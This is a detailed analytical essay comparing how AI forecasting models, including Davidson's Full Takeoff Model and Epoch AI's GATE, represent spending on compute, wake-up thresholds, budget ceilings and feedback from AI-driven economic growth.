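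The paper takes its future spending path from OpenAI's projection of its compute spending up to 2030, as reported by *The Information*. It assumes that spending then keeps growing at the 2029–2030 rate and that FLOP per dollar keeps improving at its 2018–2025 rate. On this path, compute grows about as fast as before until around 2028 and more slowly afterward. AI that completes one-month tasks with 50% reliability arrives in 2033, instead of 2029 by simple extrapolation. At 80% reliability, it arrives seven years later than by extrapolation.

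The delay is longer at 80% because AI reaches that milestone later, so more of the progress toward it falls in the slow period. If growth drops to a fraction s of its old rate, then

delay = (1/s − 1) × years from the slowdown to the milestone on the old trend

With growth at a third of its old rate, a milestone due one year after the slowdown comes two years late, and one due three years after it comes six years late. The delays grow if the leveling off in the Llama and Qwen data is real. In a version that allows for it, the milestone of one-week tasks at 50% reliability comes seven years late instead of two.

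Whitfill and his coauthors call the scenario "primarily illustrative", and a companion web app lets users enter any other compute path in FLOP or dollars. The seven-year delay depends as much on OpenAI's plans as on the equations. Those plans presumably include guesses about future revenue, so the path already reflects the company's view of how AI's success will pay for more compute. If OpenAI's products do much better or worse than it expected in 2025, the path will be wrong.

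### Whether supplied paths are good enough

A supplied path is attractive mainly because everyone can see and replace it. People who disagree about how much investors will spend can still agree on what a given amount of compute would achieve. The modeler also doesn't need a theory of investment, which would add parameters that are hard to estimate. The AI Futures Model already has 33 parameters, and Kwa built his eight-parameter version partly because he found the full model complex.

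Supplied paths also suit policy questions, where a rule sets compute from outside. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose that AI companies shift compute from capabilities research to serving customers and safety research. They roughly estimate that capping the capabilities share at 15% from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. If governments enforced the cap, investors' enthusiasm wouldn't undo it, although more total compute would increase the amount that 15% allows.

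The main objection, as with Cotra's schedule, is that a supplied path can pair spending with AI progress in ways that make little economic sense. In most of Kwa's simulations, AI research produces 300 to 3,000 times as much by 2035 as it does today. Yet compute grows about 1.9-fold that year in every simulation, including those where automation has gone slowly. Investors seem unlikely to fund the same growth in compute whether automation has gone quickly or slowly.

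Kwa states that neither his model nor the AI Futures Model tracks the economic feedback that GATE does. The omission is reasonable given his aim of predicting when AI will automate research, since much of the extra investment would come after that. His median date for 99% automation is 2032. The omission is harder to justify in forecasts of what happens afterward, and this reasoning doesn't account for money that AI earns in the years before, when automation is only partial. A modeler could assign higher spending paths to the simulations in which AI improves quickly, but choosing those paths requires a theory of how investment responds to capability, and supplying paths was meant to avoid the need for one.

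Recent evidence from Anthropic challenges both models' treatment of compute. METR spent 11 weeks there between August and October 2026. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain this, and it tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance. The estimated speedup is uncertain, ranging from 1.1-fold to 2.9-fold depending on how one analyzes the benchmarks. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). If METR is right, research labor matters far more than Whitfill and his coauthors assumed.

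*R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) argues that AI directly accounts for less than half of that acceleration. When AI makes researchers more productive, a company has a strong incentive to give them more compute for experiments. In Tadepalli's equation, software progress is proportional to labor^0.55 × research compute^0.45, so doubling labor alone speeds up progress 1.46-fold, while doubling both inputs speeds it up twofold. His argument is consistent with METR's finding about training compute, because experiments are a separate use, and it would preserve part of the compute-based explanation. However, research compute would then depend on AI's capabilities, which neither model allows for. Tadepalli infers the increase in research compute partly from Anthropic's incentives. If he is right, the increase could begin well before new data centers open, since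 a developer can move chips from other work to experiments without raising its total spending.

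## Spending that speeds up once AI reaches a capability threshold

Davidson's Full Takeoff Model uses one of the simplest rules for making spending respond to AI's progress. Investment in AI grows at roughly its recent rates until AI can readily automate 6% of cognitive tasks, and then grows at faster rates. Davidson calls this change "wake-up".

### The 6% threshold

Davidson expected a wake-up because AI could earn far more than people were spending on it. In the *Takeoff speeds report*, the long version of his study, he argues that AI could add tens of trillions of dollars a year to the world economy even before it can do everything people can. The market for AI chips was then worth about $20 billion, and he guessed that spending on software workers for advanced AI was between $10 billion and $100 billion a year. He expected governments, militaries and the heads of large tech companies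 to notice this gap at some point, and then to raise investment as fast as they could until it reached trillions of dollars a year. This would happen at the latest when AI was actually producing that much value, but he thought impressive demonstrations would probably trigger it much earlier.

To make that moment measurable, Davidson uses the share of cognitive tasks that AI can readily automate, weighting each task by what people earned from it in 2020. "Readily" means that organizations could profitably adapt their work to the AI within a year, and that enough chips exist to replace everyone who does the task. A task can count before anyone has adopted the AI for it. Workers earn about half of the world's roughly $100 trillion output, so 1% of tasks is worth about $500 billion a year and the 6% threshold about $3 trillion. Davidson estimated that AI at the time was below 1%.

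The 6% is a best guess, and the date of wake-up depends on many other uncertain inputs, so the *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* gives a probability distribution over the year of wake-up. Davidson thinks it very likely that wake-up will have happened by the time AI can readily automate 20% of tasks. He defines "takeoff" as the period from that point to full automation. An outside reviewer, in *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*, suggested starting takeoff at wake-up instead, so that readers would have one less concept to track.

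To estimate when spending speeds up (the "wake-up"), the model needs to know how much effective compute it takes to train AI that can do 6% of cognitive tasks. The user enters the compute needed for AI that can do all cognitive tasks (10^36 FLOP with 2020 algorithms, in Davidson's best guess) and how many times less is needed for AI that can do 20% of them (10,000 times less). From these inputs, a fixed formula calculates the requirements for other percentages, which gives a 6% threshold of about 5 × 10^30 FLOP.

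The formula has the odd effect of bringing investment forward when full automation is assumed to need more compute. Suppose a user decides that full automation takes 1,000 times more compute than Davidson thought, but doesn't change the requirement for 20% of tasks. The formula stretches the whole scale, including the part below 20%, so the requirement for 6% of tasks falls about tenfold and wake-up comes about two and a half years earlier. Davidson's suggested rationale is that if tasks above the 20% mark are bunched together in difficulty, tasks below it probably are too. This seems reasonable as a general tendency, but it is weak support for a formula that determines when investors change their behavior.

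### Growth before and after wake-up

The table gives continuous growth rates. The training budget is world spending on computation times the largest run's share of that spending, so the first two rows add up to the third.

| | Before wake-up, 2022 to 2030 | After wake-up | After wake-up, once the share hits its limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| World spending on computation | 20% | 22% | 22% |
| Share in the largest run | 55% | 75% | 0% |
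| Training budget | 75% | 97% | 22% |

The rates before wake-up follow from rough projections in the *Takeoff speeds report*. Davidson expected world spending to be about five times as high in 2030 as in 2022, and the largest run to cost about 400 times as much ($4 billion instead of $10 million). If wake-up hasn't happened by 2030, the share stops growing until it does, so the training budget grows only as fast as world spending. The effect of wake-up therefore depends a lot on its timing. Before 2030 it raises the growth of the training budget modestly, from 75% to 97%. After 2030 the budget goes from slow growth to nearly tripling every year.

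Wake-up hardly changes the growth of world spending. Davidson thinks chip production will be the bottleneck by then, and 22% a year (a doubling about every three years) is his guess at how fast factories could expand. He would be surprised by less than 10% or more than 40%. Because of this bottleneck, "spending" here means the number of chips. He leaves out the price increases that a rush for chips would cause, so actual dollar spending would grow faster than the model shows.

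He calls his figure for the share's growth a "wild guess". He estimates that the share of AI chips in the largest run grew about 150% a year from 2012 to 2018, or tenfold every 18 months. He expected slower growth after that because it gets harder to split a training run efficiently across so many chips, but he could imagine anything from 55% to 450%.

Davidson's documents also give different values for the central figure. The report's summary of its estimates gives 75%, while the passage that derives the rate gives 110%, which matches the yearly tripling that he mislabels as 72% in his shorter summary. The headline rate of 97% for the training budget adds 22% and 75%. If the share tripled each year, the headline rate would be 132%, and the budget would grow 3.7-fold a year instead of 2.6-fold. The lower rate fits his other numbers better, since he has total effective compute growing by about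 0.7 orders of magnitude a year just after wake-up. A tenfold rise in the share takes 3.1 years at 75% and 2.1 years at 110%.

The share can't grow forever, and Davidson puts the realistic maximum for one training run at 10% of the computation that the world's chips could do in a year, for example 30% of the chips for four months. In mid-2022 the largest run was three to four orders of magnitude below that. He expected the gap to shrink to one or two orders of magnitude by 2030, because training budgets were growing much faster than the supply of chips.

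Wake-up causes a short burst of spending growth followed by a long period of moderate growth. Suppose it comes in 2030, when the largest run costs $4 billion and its share is a tenth of the maximum. At 97% growth, the budget reaches about $79 billion in three years. The share is then at its limit, so growth falls to 22%, and the budget takes more than another 11 years to reach $1 trillion (ignoring economic growth).

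Research spending also speeds up, with annual growth in inputs rising from about 4% to 17% for hardware research and from about 20% to 25% for software research. However, hardware progress in the model depends on cumulative spending on hardware research, with each doubling of that total giving about five doublings of FLOP per dollar. The total responds slowly to changes in annual spending. If annual spending has been growing 5% a year and switches to 17%, the total takes about eight years to start growing faster than 10% a year. Davidson worried that this was too slow, because funders might double hardware research spending in one step after wake-up, while the model changes only the growth rate.

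### The spending ceilings

The *Takeoff speeds report* also caps world spending on computation, but it gives inconsistent figures for the cap. The main text says that the model lets this spending rise to 10% of gross world product. The largest run can take a tenth of that, or 1% of gross world product, which matches the ceiling in Davidson's summary. But the next sentence of the report is "Why 30%?", and a footnote uses 30% to derive a ceiling of 3% for the largest run. A later passage about research budgets also refers to an assumed $30 trillion a year for semiconductors. These higher figures look like remnants of an earlier draft. Davidson's direct descriptions of the model indicate that it uses 10% and 1%.

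Davidson arrived at 10% by starting from wages, which are about 60% of GDP. If AI does the work of human brains, the world might spend a similar share of its income on renting chips. He cut this to 10% because running AI has other costs, and because shortages of other inputs, such as machines and buildings, could limit what people will pay for AI's work. The resulting 1% for the largest training run is four times Cotra's ceiling of about 0.25% of gross world product. The confusion over 10% and 30% probably has little effect on Davidson's dates, because AI in his simulations can usually do all cognitive tasks before spending gets that high.

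### What is endogenous about the rule

Leaving out the ceilings, the rule for the training budget after 2030 comes down to three cases:

- AI can readily automate less than 6% of tasks: the budget grows as fast as world spending on computation.
- AI can readily automate 6% or more, and the largest run's share is below 10%: the budget grows 97% a year.
- The share has reached 10%: the budget grows 22% a year.

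The date of the switch is endogenous because the simulation calculates what AI can do, but the growth rates before and after it are inputs that Davidson chose. AI that can do 5% of tasks attracts no more investment than AI that can do 1%, and after the switch, further progress doesn't make investors more willing to spend. AI progress otherwise affects the training budget only through economic growth, because the model sets spending as a share of world output.

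Davidson writes in his summary that investment could speed up because AI companies reinvest their revenue, or because demonstrations attract outside money. He estimates the overall rate without modeling either in detail. The difference matters because revenue comes from products that customers already pay for, while outside investors can fund AI that doesn't exist yet.

The model also doesn't include companies weighing the cost of a training run against the profit they expect. When a commenter asked about profit incentives, Davidson called their absence a significant weakness. He said his forecast could be too fast if, for example, AI companies keep so little of the value they create that they can't raise money for runs much above $5 billion, even after many important actors have woken up. That can't happen in his model. In the example above, the budget passes $5 billion within three months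 of wake-up and keeps growing, whether or not the earlier runs made money.

He does link some of the inputs statistically. Across thousands of runs with randomly drawn inputs, simulations with fast investment growth in one area tend to have fast growth in the others. Investment also tends to grow faster in simulations where full automation takes less compute, because investment then starts from a lower base. These correlations make the combinations of inputs more plausible, but the growth rates still don't respond to anything that happens within a simulation.

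Davidson mentioned in his reply that Epoch AI was working on a model in which investors maximize future profits. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who reviewed Epoch AI's later model, *GATE*, thought it was better than earlier models such as Davidson's at representing how money is earned from AI and reinvested. But Davidson's rule is easier to understand. Someone who thinks 97% is too high can enter a different number, whereas in a model with optimizing investors, spending growth depends on assumptions that are much harder to check against experience.

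### Was there a wake-up between 2022 and 2026?

In *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*, the reviewer also objected that Davidson hadn't validated the model. The reviewer suggested starting it in 2012 to see how well it predicted the next ten years, or picking surprising predictions that people could check by about 2027. Researchers can test the wake-up rule against investment since 2022.

Training budgets have grown faster than Davidson expected them to grow even after wake-up. Epoch AI estimates continuous growth of 125% a year, compared with his 97%. Davidson counts chips, not dollars, so a fairer comparison divides the growth in training computation (fivefold a year) by the improvement in chips (1.49-fold). That gives 3.4-fold growth a year, or a continuous 121%, which is still faster than his figure, although much of the data is from before 2025.

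Total investment has exceeded the model's projection by a wider margin. Davidson put AI investment in the tens of billions of dollars, and AI capital expenditure is now close to $1 trillion a year. Even from a starting point of $100 billion, that is a tenfold rise in about four years, or 58% a year, compared with 22% in Davidson's model. The two totals don't cover exactly the same things, and part of the rise may have come from chip factories switching from other products to AI chips. Such switching has to end once most chips are for AI, which is why Davidson gave little weight to the growth of the AI chip market.

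On Davidson's best guesses, spending took off well before AI reached the 6% threshold. Nobody measures the share of tasks that AI can readily automate, but Davidson's scale allows a rough estimate. The largest training run in mid-2022 used about 2 × 10^24 FLOP. If compute grew fivefold a year, the largest run in mid-2025 would use 2.5 × 10^26 FLOP. If algorithms also improved threefold a year from 2020, that multiplies the figure by about 240, to 6 × 10^28 effective FLOP. The threshold is about 80 times higher, and on these trends the largest run would reach it around early 2027. Capital expenditure by the big US tech companies was already in the hundreds of billions of dollars in 2025.

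The scale may also be wrong, and AI could already readily automate 6% of tasks in 2025. Davidson's estimate of 10^36 FLOP for full automation is very uncertain. A much lower requirement would fit the AI Futures Project's recent forecasts better and would move the threshold to an earlier date. The spending data don't show whether investors responded early or AI reached the threshold early.

The obvious candidate for a single moment when spending sped up is the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. If it had worked like Davidson's switch, the growth of AI companies' own computation should have jumped soon afterward. But the steady growth of OpenAI's research compute up to 2025, on which Whitfill and his coauthors based their model, shows no such jump. Capital expenditure by the big tech companies surged later and was still rising steeply in 2026, more than three years after ChatGPT came out.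 This looks more like a gradual response, in which different investors sped up their spending at different times.

Even the steady growth could reflect a wake-up, though. Growth at that pace requires several times as much money each year. Companies can pay for a $10 million run out of an ordinary research budget, but not a $1 billion run, and Cotra had expected growth to slow down at about that level. Without ChatGPT, it might have. The wake-up could then have prevented a slowdown, which is much harder to detect in the data than a jump.

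A modeler could allow for a gradual response with a small change to the rule:

growth of the training budget = slow rate + w × (fast rate − slow rate)

Here w is the fraction of potential investment controlled by people who have woken up. If everyone wakes up at 6%, w jumps from 0 to 1, as in Davidson's model. If some investors respond at 1% and some governments only at 15%, w rises gradually. With a slow rate of 20% and a fast rate of 97%, the budget grows 58% a year when w is 0.5. This version needs an extra input for how widely the thresholds are spread, but it allows spending growth to speed up before 6%, and it seems more realistic because Davidson's key actors differ so much.

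Whether the response is sudden or gradual affects both when spending rises and how fast AI improves afterward. If the wake-up is late and sudden, the largest training run will be using only a tiny share of the world's chips when it happens. In the *Takeoff speeds report*, Davidson describes how one actor could then buy most of a year's output from Nvidia or the chip manufacturer TSMC and make the largest run 100 times bigger. He points out that scaling up early would prevent such a jump by leaving too little room for it. But early scaling might also cause the wake-up, bringing advanced AI forward by many years.

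Four years of fast growth don't seem to have used up that room. The AI chips sold by the end of 2025, equivalent to about 20 million H100s, could do about 6 × 10^29 FLOP in a year. Extending the fivefold trend to that date puts the largest training run at about 6 × 10^26 FLOP, or 0.1% of the total, so Davidson's limit of 10% would still allow a hundredfold increase. In practice the room is probably smaller, since by Epoch AI's estimate the five best-equipped developers use an average of less than 10% each of the computation in operation. To reach Davidson's limit, a typical one would have to put all its chips into a single training run for more than a year, leaving none for experiments or customers.

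## Economic growth from AI and the ceiling on training budgets

AI can also make room for larger training budgets without making anyone more willing to invest in it. If the most that people will spend on a training run is a fixed share of output, the limit rises whenever output does. With s for the share and Y for annual output,

ceiling = s × Y

g(ceiling) = g(s) + g(Y)

where g is the continuous growth rate. Davidson's wake-up raises the share of output that goes to AI, while economic growth raises Y. Cotra's 1% ceiling also rises with output, but only at the 3% a year she fixed in advance. The ceiling is endogenous only if the model calculates output from what AI can do.

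The table shows what growth does to the ceiling when the share stays constant.

| Annual growth of output | Ceiling after ten years | Rise in orders of magnitude | Years until the ceiling is 10,000 times as high |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 1.3 times as high | 0.13 | 312 |
| 7% | 2 times as high | 0.29 | 136 |
| 20% | 6 times as high | 0.79 | 51 |
| 30% | 14 times as high | 1.14 | 35 |

The last column uses 10,000 because Davidson's gap in effective compute between 20% and full automation is four orders of magnitude. Ten years of 30% growth would cover little more than a quarter of that gap.

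Better chips and algorithms have to close most of the gap. At their recent continuous rates (0.40 and 1.10 a year), they would close all of it in about six years with no increase in spending. If the budget is already at its ceiling, raising output growth from 3% to 30% shortens the time needed only from 6.0 years to 5.2. Growth matters more if chips and algorithms improve slowly. Cotra expected them to improve at about 28% a year each, and at those rates the same change in growth shortens the time from 15.6 years to 11.2.

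Raising the ceiling also has no effect on a budget that is well below it. Davidson's ceiling for a single training run is around $1 trillion. If a run costs $1 billion today, the cost would take five and a half years to reach that ceiling, even if it kept rising 3.5-fold a year.

### How Davidson's model passes growth on to budgets

In Davidson's model, growth raises the training budget long before it reaches the ceiling, because the budget is a product of three things:

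training budget = world output × share spent on computation × share of computation in the largest run

He estimates that world spending on computation grows 22% a year after wake-up, with 3% from output growth and 19% from the rising share of output spent on computation. If AI raises output growth from 3% to 7%, world spending on computation grows 26% a year, and the growth rate of the training budget also rises by four percentage points. The *Takeoff speeds report* calls this rule conservative because a world short of computation would probably use AI to expand chip production faster than the rest of the economy.

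To estimate how much AI adds to output, Davidson starts with a simple production function:

Y = K^0.5 × L^(0.5 × (1 − f)) × C^(0.5 × f)

K is physical capital such as machines and buildings, L is human labor, C is the effective compute that runs AI, and f is the fraction of cognitive tasks that AI has taken over. The exponents reflect Davidson's assumption that half of world income pays for cognitive work. A 1% increase in C raises output by 0.5 × f percent. He assumes that C grows about 100% a year, so AI adds 3 percentage points to economic growth when it does 6% of cognitive tasks, 10 points at 20%, and 22.5 points at 45%.

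He therefore concludes that automation becomes important for spending at roughly 45%, when its contribution overtakes the 22% growth that comes from people's investment decisions. Below that level, automation still contributes, but less than human investment does. At 45%, AI alone would make the world economy grow by a quarter every year. In research on chips and algorithms, AI overtakes human investment earlier, at about 25% automation, mainly because physical capital matters less there than in the wider economy.

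Both numbers behind the 45% now look too low. If the computing power of new chips grows 2.5-fold a year and algorithms improve threefold, C grows at a continuous rate of about 200% a year. Spending has also grown faster than Davidson expected. According to Epoch AI, capital expenditure at the largest cloud companies is rising about 70% a year, a continuous rate of 53%. With both numbers updated, the threshold is about 53%. The two errors nearly cancel, so his estimate holds up fairly well.

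Latham-Proença (2026), in *Catch-up growth after AI*, gets much less growth from the same amount of automation. In his model, growth in the leading economies rises from 2% a year to 7.7% when machines do half of the tasks that people do now, 12.1% when they do three quarters and 18% when they do all of them. His formula gives 7% growth at 45% automation, enough to double the ceiling in ten years. He takes the 18% from simulations by the economists Korinek and Suh, and varies it from 10% to 30%.

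### The timing problem

AI has to be in use before it can enlarge the economy, and the extra output can only pay for later systems. If capabilities improve quickly, most of the growth may come too late to fund the training runs that matter for the forecast. Davidson reports how fast world output is growing in his simulations at various times before AI can readily automate all cognitive tasks:

| Years before full automation | Median doubling time of world output | Equivalent annual growth |
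|---|---|---|
| 10 | 21.1 years | 3.3% |
| 5 | 8.4 years | 8.6% |
| 2 | 2.4 years | 33% |
| 1 | 0.7 years | 169% |

If growth changes smoothly between these dates, output roughly doubles from ten years before full automation to two years before. If the share of output available for training stays constant, that raises the ceiling by about a third of an order of magnitude, and some of the increase would have happened without AI. The explosive growth comes in the last two years. By then, a developer planning the decisive training run needs to have raised much of the money, especially if it has to build a data center first.

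Even these figures probably put growth too early. The model has no delay between developing an AI system and using it throughout the economy, which Davidson says strongly suggests that the growth rates are too high.

Latham-Proença allows for slower deployment by spreading the transition over 15 years, with automation following an S-shaped curve. On his central settings, half the tasks are automated after seven and a half years, but output is only about a third higher than at the start. When automation is complete, output is 3.7 times its starting level. Growth that slow would add little to training budgets in the first half of the transition.

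The timing problem is less serious if the interval between useful AI and AI that can do everything is long. In Davidson's simulations, the median time from 20% to 100% automation is about three years, but in a tenth of them it is 12.5 years or more, which is long enough for growth to pay for several generations of larger training runs. If the effective compute required for full automation is held fixed, his model also reaches it sooner when the gap in effective compute between 20% and 100% automation is wider, because the weaker AI arrives earlier and has longer to help.

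Investors could also lend against expected growth. Developers would then get money sooner, but in the formula this raises s, because spending rises before output does.

### From extra output to money for training

Output might grow later than AI's abilities suggest, or by less. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, notes that AI able to automate most cognitive work may exist well before automation becomes widespread. Some adoption is already quick. In a survey of 1,106 employed adults, described in Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*, one in five US workers said that AI now does work they once gave to a coworker or contractor. But this figure counts people who hand over an occasional task the same as people who hand over most of the job, so it is weak evidence of the share of work that AI does.

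Davidson expects shorter delays in AI research and chip production, which face less regulation and don't depend on winning over wary customers. If he is right, slow adoption would limit growth in the ceiling on training budgets more than it would limit progress in chips and algorithms.

Tasks that AI can't do also limit growth. When AI takes over a fraction x of tasks, people can concentrate on the rest, which multiplies output by at least 1/(1 − x). Running more copies of the AI raises output further, but with diminishing returns, because the remaining human tasks become the bottleneck. With Davidson's best guess for the strength of that bottleneck, the total gain can't exceed 1/(1 − x)^3:

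| Share of tasks AI does | Smallest gain in output | Largest gain in output |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.25-fold | 2-fold |
| 50% | 2-fold | 8-fold |
| 75% | 4-fold | 64-fold |

For a given level of automation, these limits apply however much computation is available. At 50% automation, the ceiling can rise by at most 0.9 orders of magnitude. The calculation also leaves out physical capital, which would lower the limit further. Davidson's "wild guess" is that unlimited AI able to do every cognitive task would raise world output only about sixfold if the stock of machines and buildings stayed the same, but would speed up hardware research about 100-fold. Physical bottlenecks therefore weaken the route through economic growth much more than the route through better chips.

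The companies that train AI might not receive much of the extra output, either. Epoch AI estimates that the price of a given level of AI performance has fallen by about 47% a quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year. At that rate, a job that cost a customer $1,000 would cost less than $80 a year later. The customer keeps the savings, but the AI company needs to sell 13 times as much of the same service to keep its revenue steady, unless it can charge more for better models. A government could tax the gains to fund a training run, as the United States funded Apollo, but a company has to earn the money or raise it from investors. If output doubles while the share that developers can raise halves, the ceiling on training budgets stays the same.

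The growth itself may also use up much of the new output. Latham-Proença points out that Korinek and Suh's 18% growth depends on an investment share of 56%. In their economy, each dollar of capital produces 50 cents of output a year and 10% of the capital wears out, so

growth = 0.56 × 0.50 − 0.10 = 0.18

With an investment share of 25%, the same economy would grow only 2.5% a year. Fast growth therefore requires enormous investment in robots, factories, power plants and data centers, and a large training run would compete with these for money and materials. The run would still be easier to afford than in a stagnant economy, but not all of the added output would be available for training.

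Latham-Proença assumes that poorer countries get the boost from AI about ten years after the leading economies. If so, a ceiling based on US output, like Cotra's, would start rising quickly earlier than one based on world output, like Davidson's.

### Frontier labs' share of the world's computation

So far, AI spending has grown mainly by taking a larger share of output. Epoch AI finds that investment in computing infrastructure rose from 0.7% of US GDP to 1.4% in the first quarter of 2026. If GDP grew 3% a year and the share stayed constant, spending would take 23 years to double. Official statistics miss some of AI's contribution, including most of the income that Nvidia generates in the United States. Epoch AI estimates that measured US growth has been about 0.3 percentage points too low as a result, and that the gap could widen to 2 points by 2028. An extra 2 points of growth a year would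 raise the ceiling on training budgets by only about 22% over a decade.

A developer can also increase its computation faster than the industry by using a larger share of the world's chips. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of about 100,000 H100 chips at the end of 2023, 400,000 a year later and 1.7 million at the end of 2025. OpenAI's computation therefore grew roughly fourfold a year, while the world's stock of AI computation tripled in 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic together used about 15% to 20% of the computation in operation at the end of 2025.

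These shares can't keep rising for long. In Epoch AI's example, two developers that outgrow the industry hold most of the world's AI computation within five years and can then hardly grow faster than the total. They could keep up their earlier pace only if the industry more than doubled its capital expenditure every year, and this spending already takes up most of the operating profits of the cloud companies leading the construction. Epoch AI concludes that such growth would be feasible only if AI began to speed up the economy dramatically.

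Under the formula for the ceiling, even this might not be enough. Once AI's share of output stops rising, spending can double every year only if output does too. A growth rate of 30% would fall far short. In Davidson's simulations, world output doesn't grow that fast until the last two years before full automation.

Faster growth could still postpone the slowdown. Suppose AI capital expenditure starts at 1% of world output, doubles every year and cannot exceed 10%, Davidson's limit for all computation. The doubling can continue for about three and a half years if output grows 3% a year, and for a little over five if it grows 30%.

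Epoch AI doesn't expect AI progress to stop when this happens. Even with flat capital expenditure, the stock of computation can keep growing for years, because companies add new chips faster than old ones wear out and each generation of chips is better than the last. Developers can also keep researching and training new models with a fixed amount of computation.

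## Spending chosen by an optimizing planner

The spending rules described so far all require the forecaster to supply a budget, a growth rate or a share of output. *GATE*, a model Epoch AI released in March 2025, instead derives spending from the choices of an imaginary planner who controls the whole world economy. The planner chooses how much to spend on AI each year, knowing what AI will be able to do and how people value consumption today against consumption later.

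The planner is a bit like a farmer who decides how much of each harvest to eat and how much to keep as seed. Each year, world output goes to five uses:

- consumption
- ordinary capital, such as factories and buildings
- computing capital, such as chips, chip factories and data centers
- research on better chips
- research on better algorithms

The last three together are AI investment.

### What the planner maximizes

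The planner looks for the plan with the highest total welfare:

welfare = ∫ e^(−(β − n)t) × u(c) dt, where u(c) = (c^(1−η) − 1) ÷ (1 − η)

Here c is consumption per person in year t, and u(c) is the satisfaction people get from it. The population grows at the rate n, which is 0.25% a year by default. The discount rate β, 5% a year, makes satisfaction count for less the later it comes. The parameter η sets how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. At the default of 1.45, one more dollar is worth 37% as much to someone whose consumption has doubled.

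A standard result in economics turns these parameters into the return that the planner demands on an investment:

required return = β + η × growth of consumption per person

The required return is 7.9% if consumption grows 2% a year and 34% if it grows 20% a year. Fast growth from AI raises the payoff from investment, but it also raises the required return, because it makes people in the future so rich that there is less reason to give up consumption for them today. With the default settings, the higher payoff has a much larger effect.

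### From investment to automation and back

Investment feeds back on itself in five steps:

1. Investment adds computing capacity and improves chips and algorithms.
2. The planner uses part of the capacity for training. AI can do 10% of tasks at the start. Once the largest training run passes a threshold, every tenfold increase in effective compute adds about 15 percentage points, until AI can do everything at 10^36.5 FLOP.
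3. The rest of the capacity runs "digital workers". Their number on each task is the computation assigned to it divided by the computation needed to match one person.
4. Digital workers, human workers and ordinary capital produce output.
5. The planner divides the larger output among the five uses, and the cycle repeats.

In step 1, the stock of computing capacity changes according to

dQ/dt = H × i − 0.3 × Q

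where Q is the stock in FLOP per year, H is the capacity that a dollar buys, and i is what the new capacity would cost at normal prices. The last term means that 30% of the stock wears out each year.

The planner pays more than i, because chip factories and their suppliers can't expand quickly without extra expense. Economists call this an adjustment cost. If x is the new capacity as a fraction of the existing stock (x = iH ÷ Q), the actual cost with default settings is

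cost = Q ÷ (8H) × ((1 + 2x)^4 − 1)

| New capacity in a year, relative to the stock | Cost relative to normal prices |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1.3 times |
| 30% (enough to replace worn-out chips) | 2.3 times |
| 50% | 3.8 times |
| 100% | 10 times |
| 200% | 39 times |

The exponent of 4 is a judgment, and Epoch AI considers anything from 3 to 5 plausible. Ordinary capital is much easier to expand, with new capital equal to 100% of the stock costing only 1.5 times the normal price. (Epoch AI's documentation puts the loss from adjustment costs at about 70% for someone who invests an amount equal to the whole stock of ordinary capital in one year. The model's equation gives 27%.)

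The production function in step 4 looks complicated in the paper, but at the default settings it simplifies to

Y = A × K^0.35 ÷ ∫ T_i^(−0.65) di

where Y is output, A is general productivity, K is ordinary capital and T_i is the number of workers, human and digital, on task i. The integral adds up all the tasks. The tasks with the fewest workers contribute most to it, so they hold output back. If AI supplies unlimited workers for half the tasks, those tasks drop out of the integral, but output stays limited by the other half.

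### Why this spending is fully endogenous

GATE derives the amount of investment from users' assumptions about technology, such as the compute needed for full automation, and about preferences (β and η). It has no budget schedule, no threshold at which investors start spending more, and no spending ceiling below total output. A few inputs are still exogenous, including population growth and general productivity, which stays constant.

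In Davidson's model, spending depends on what AI can already do, while GATE's planner also considers what AI will be able to do later. Epoch AI's software starts with a guess at the planner's decisions for the next 160 years and repeatedly adjusts them all to raise welfare. Automation in the 2030s therefore affects spending in 2025. If a user changes the compute requirement for full automation, spending in 2025 changes even though AI in 2025 is as capable as before.

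The planner also isn't bound by past spending habits or commitments. The adjustment cost applies to fast growth in computing capacity but not to changes in the budget, so AI spending can jump from well under 1% of world output to more than 20% in the first year. Epoch AI warns in its documentation that investment near the start of a simulation can differ a lot from actual investment because the software computes the best plan and isn't designed to match today's spending.

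### An optimum of $25 trillion

In its launch post for *GATE*, Epoch AI reported that investment in computing could exceed 10% of world output, about 50 times the level at the time. With the default settings, the planner immediately allocated 20% of output to AI development, which Epoch called unrealistic. Three months later, in *AI and explosive growth redux*, Potlogea and Ho (2025) put the optimal AI investment for 2025 at $25 trillion and the initial share at 24% of world output.

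Much of this spending comes before AI earns anything extra. By the paper's formulas, the effective compute of the largest training run must grow more than 200-fold from its starting point before AI can do any additional tasks. The planner pays for that growth because automating every task would eventually be so valuable. Workers worldwide earn about $50 trillion a year, and Potlogea and Ho argue that AI would capture much of this once it could do every task. Reaching that point even one year sooner could be worth trillions of dollars.

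Actual spending in 2025 was far smaller. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft together had $359 billion in capital spending, according to Axios' *The AI investment surge is getting even bigger* (2026). Goldman Sachs' *Global AI Investment Is Forecast to Exceed $1 Trillion in 2026* (2026) also counts private companies and companies outside the United States, and estimates AI investment at $1 trillion in 2026 and $1.8 trillion in total since 2022. That leaves about $0.8 trillion for all the years before 2026, so investment in 2025 alone must have been less than that.

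| | Amount | Share of world output |
|---|---|---|
| GATE's optimum for 2025 | $25 trillion | about 24% |
| The same with two add-ons (described below) | about $16 trillion | about 15% |
| Actual investment in 2025 | less than $0.8 trillion | less than 0.8% |
| Goldman Sachs' estimate for 2026 | $1 trillion | 0.9% |

The optimum is therefore at least 30 times what the world spent. The comparison isn't exact, because GATE's figure includes research and Goldman Sachs measures capital expenditure. But GATE's starting values for research are only about $100 billion a year for chips and $5 billion for algorithms. If we add these to actual spending, the optimum is still more than 25 times as large.

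The gap is much smaller when measured in computing power. Under GATE's adjustment costs, a planner who is buying just enough chips to replace those that wear out would get only about four times as much new capacity that year by spending 30 times as much. The planner is willing to pay these prices because early automation is so valuable in the model.

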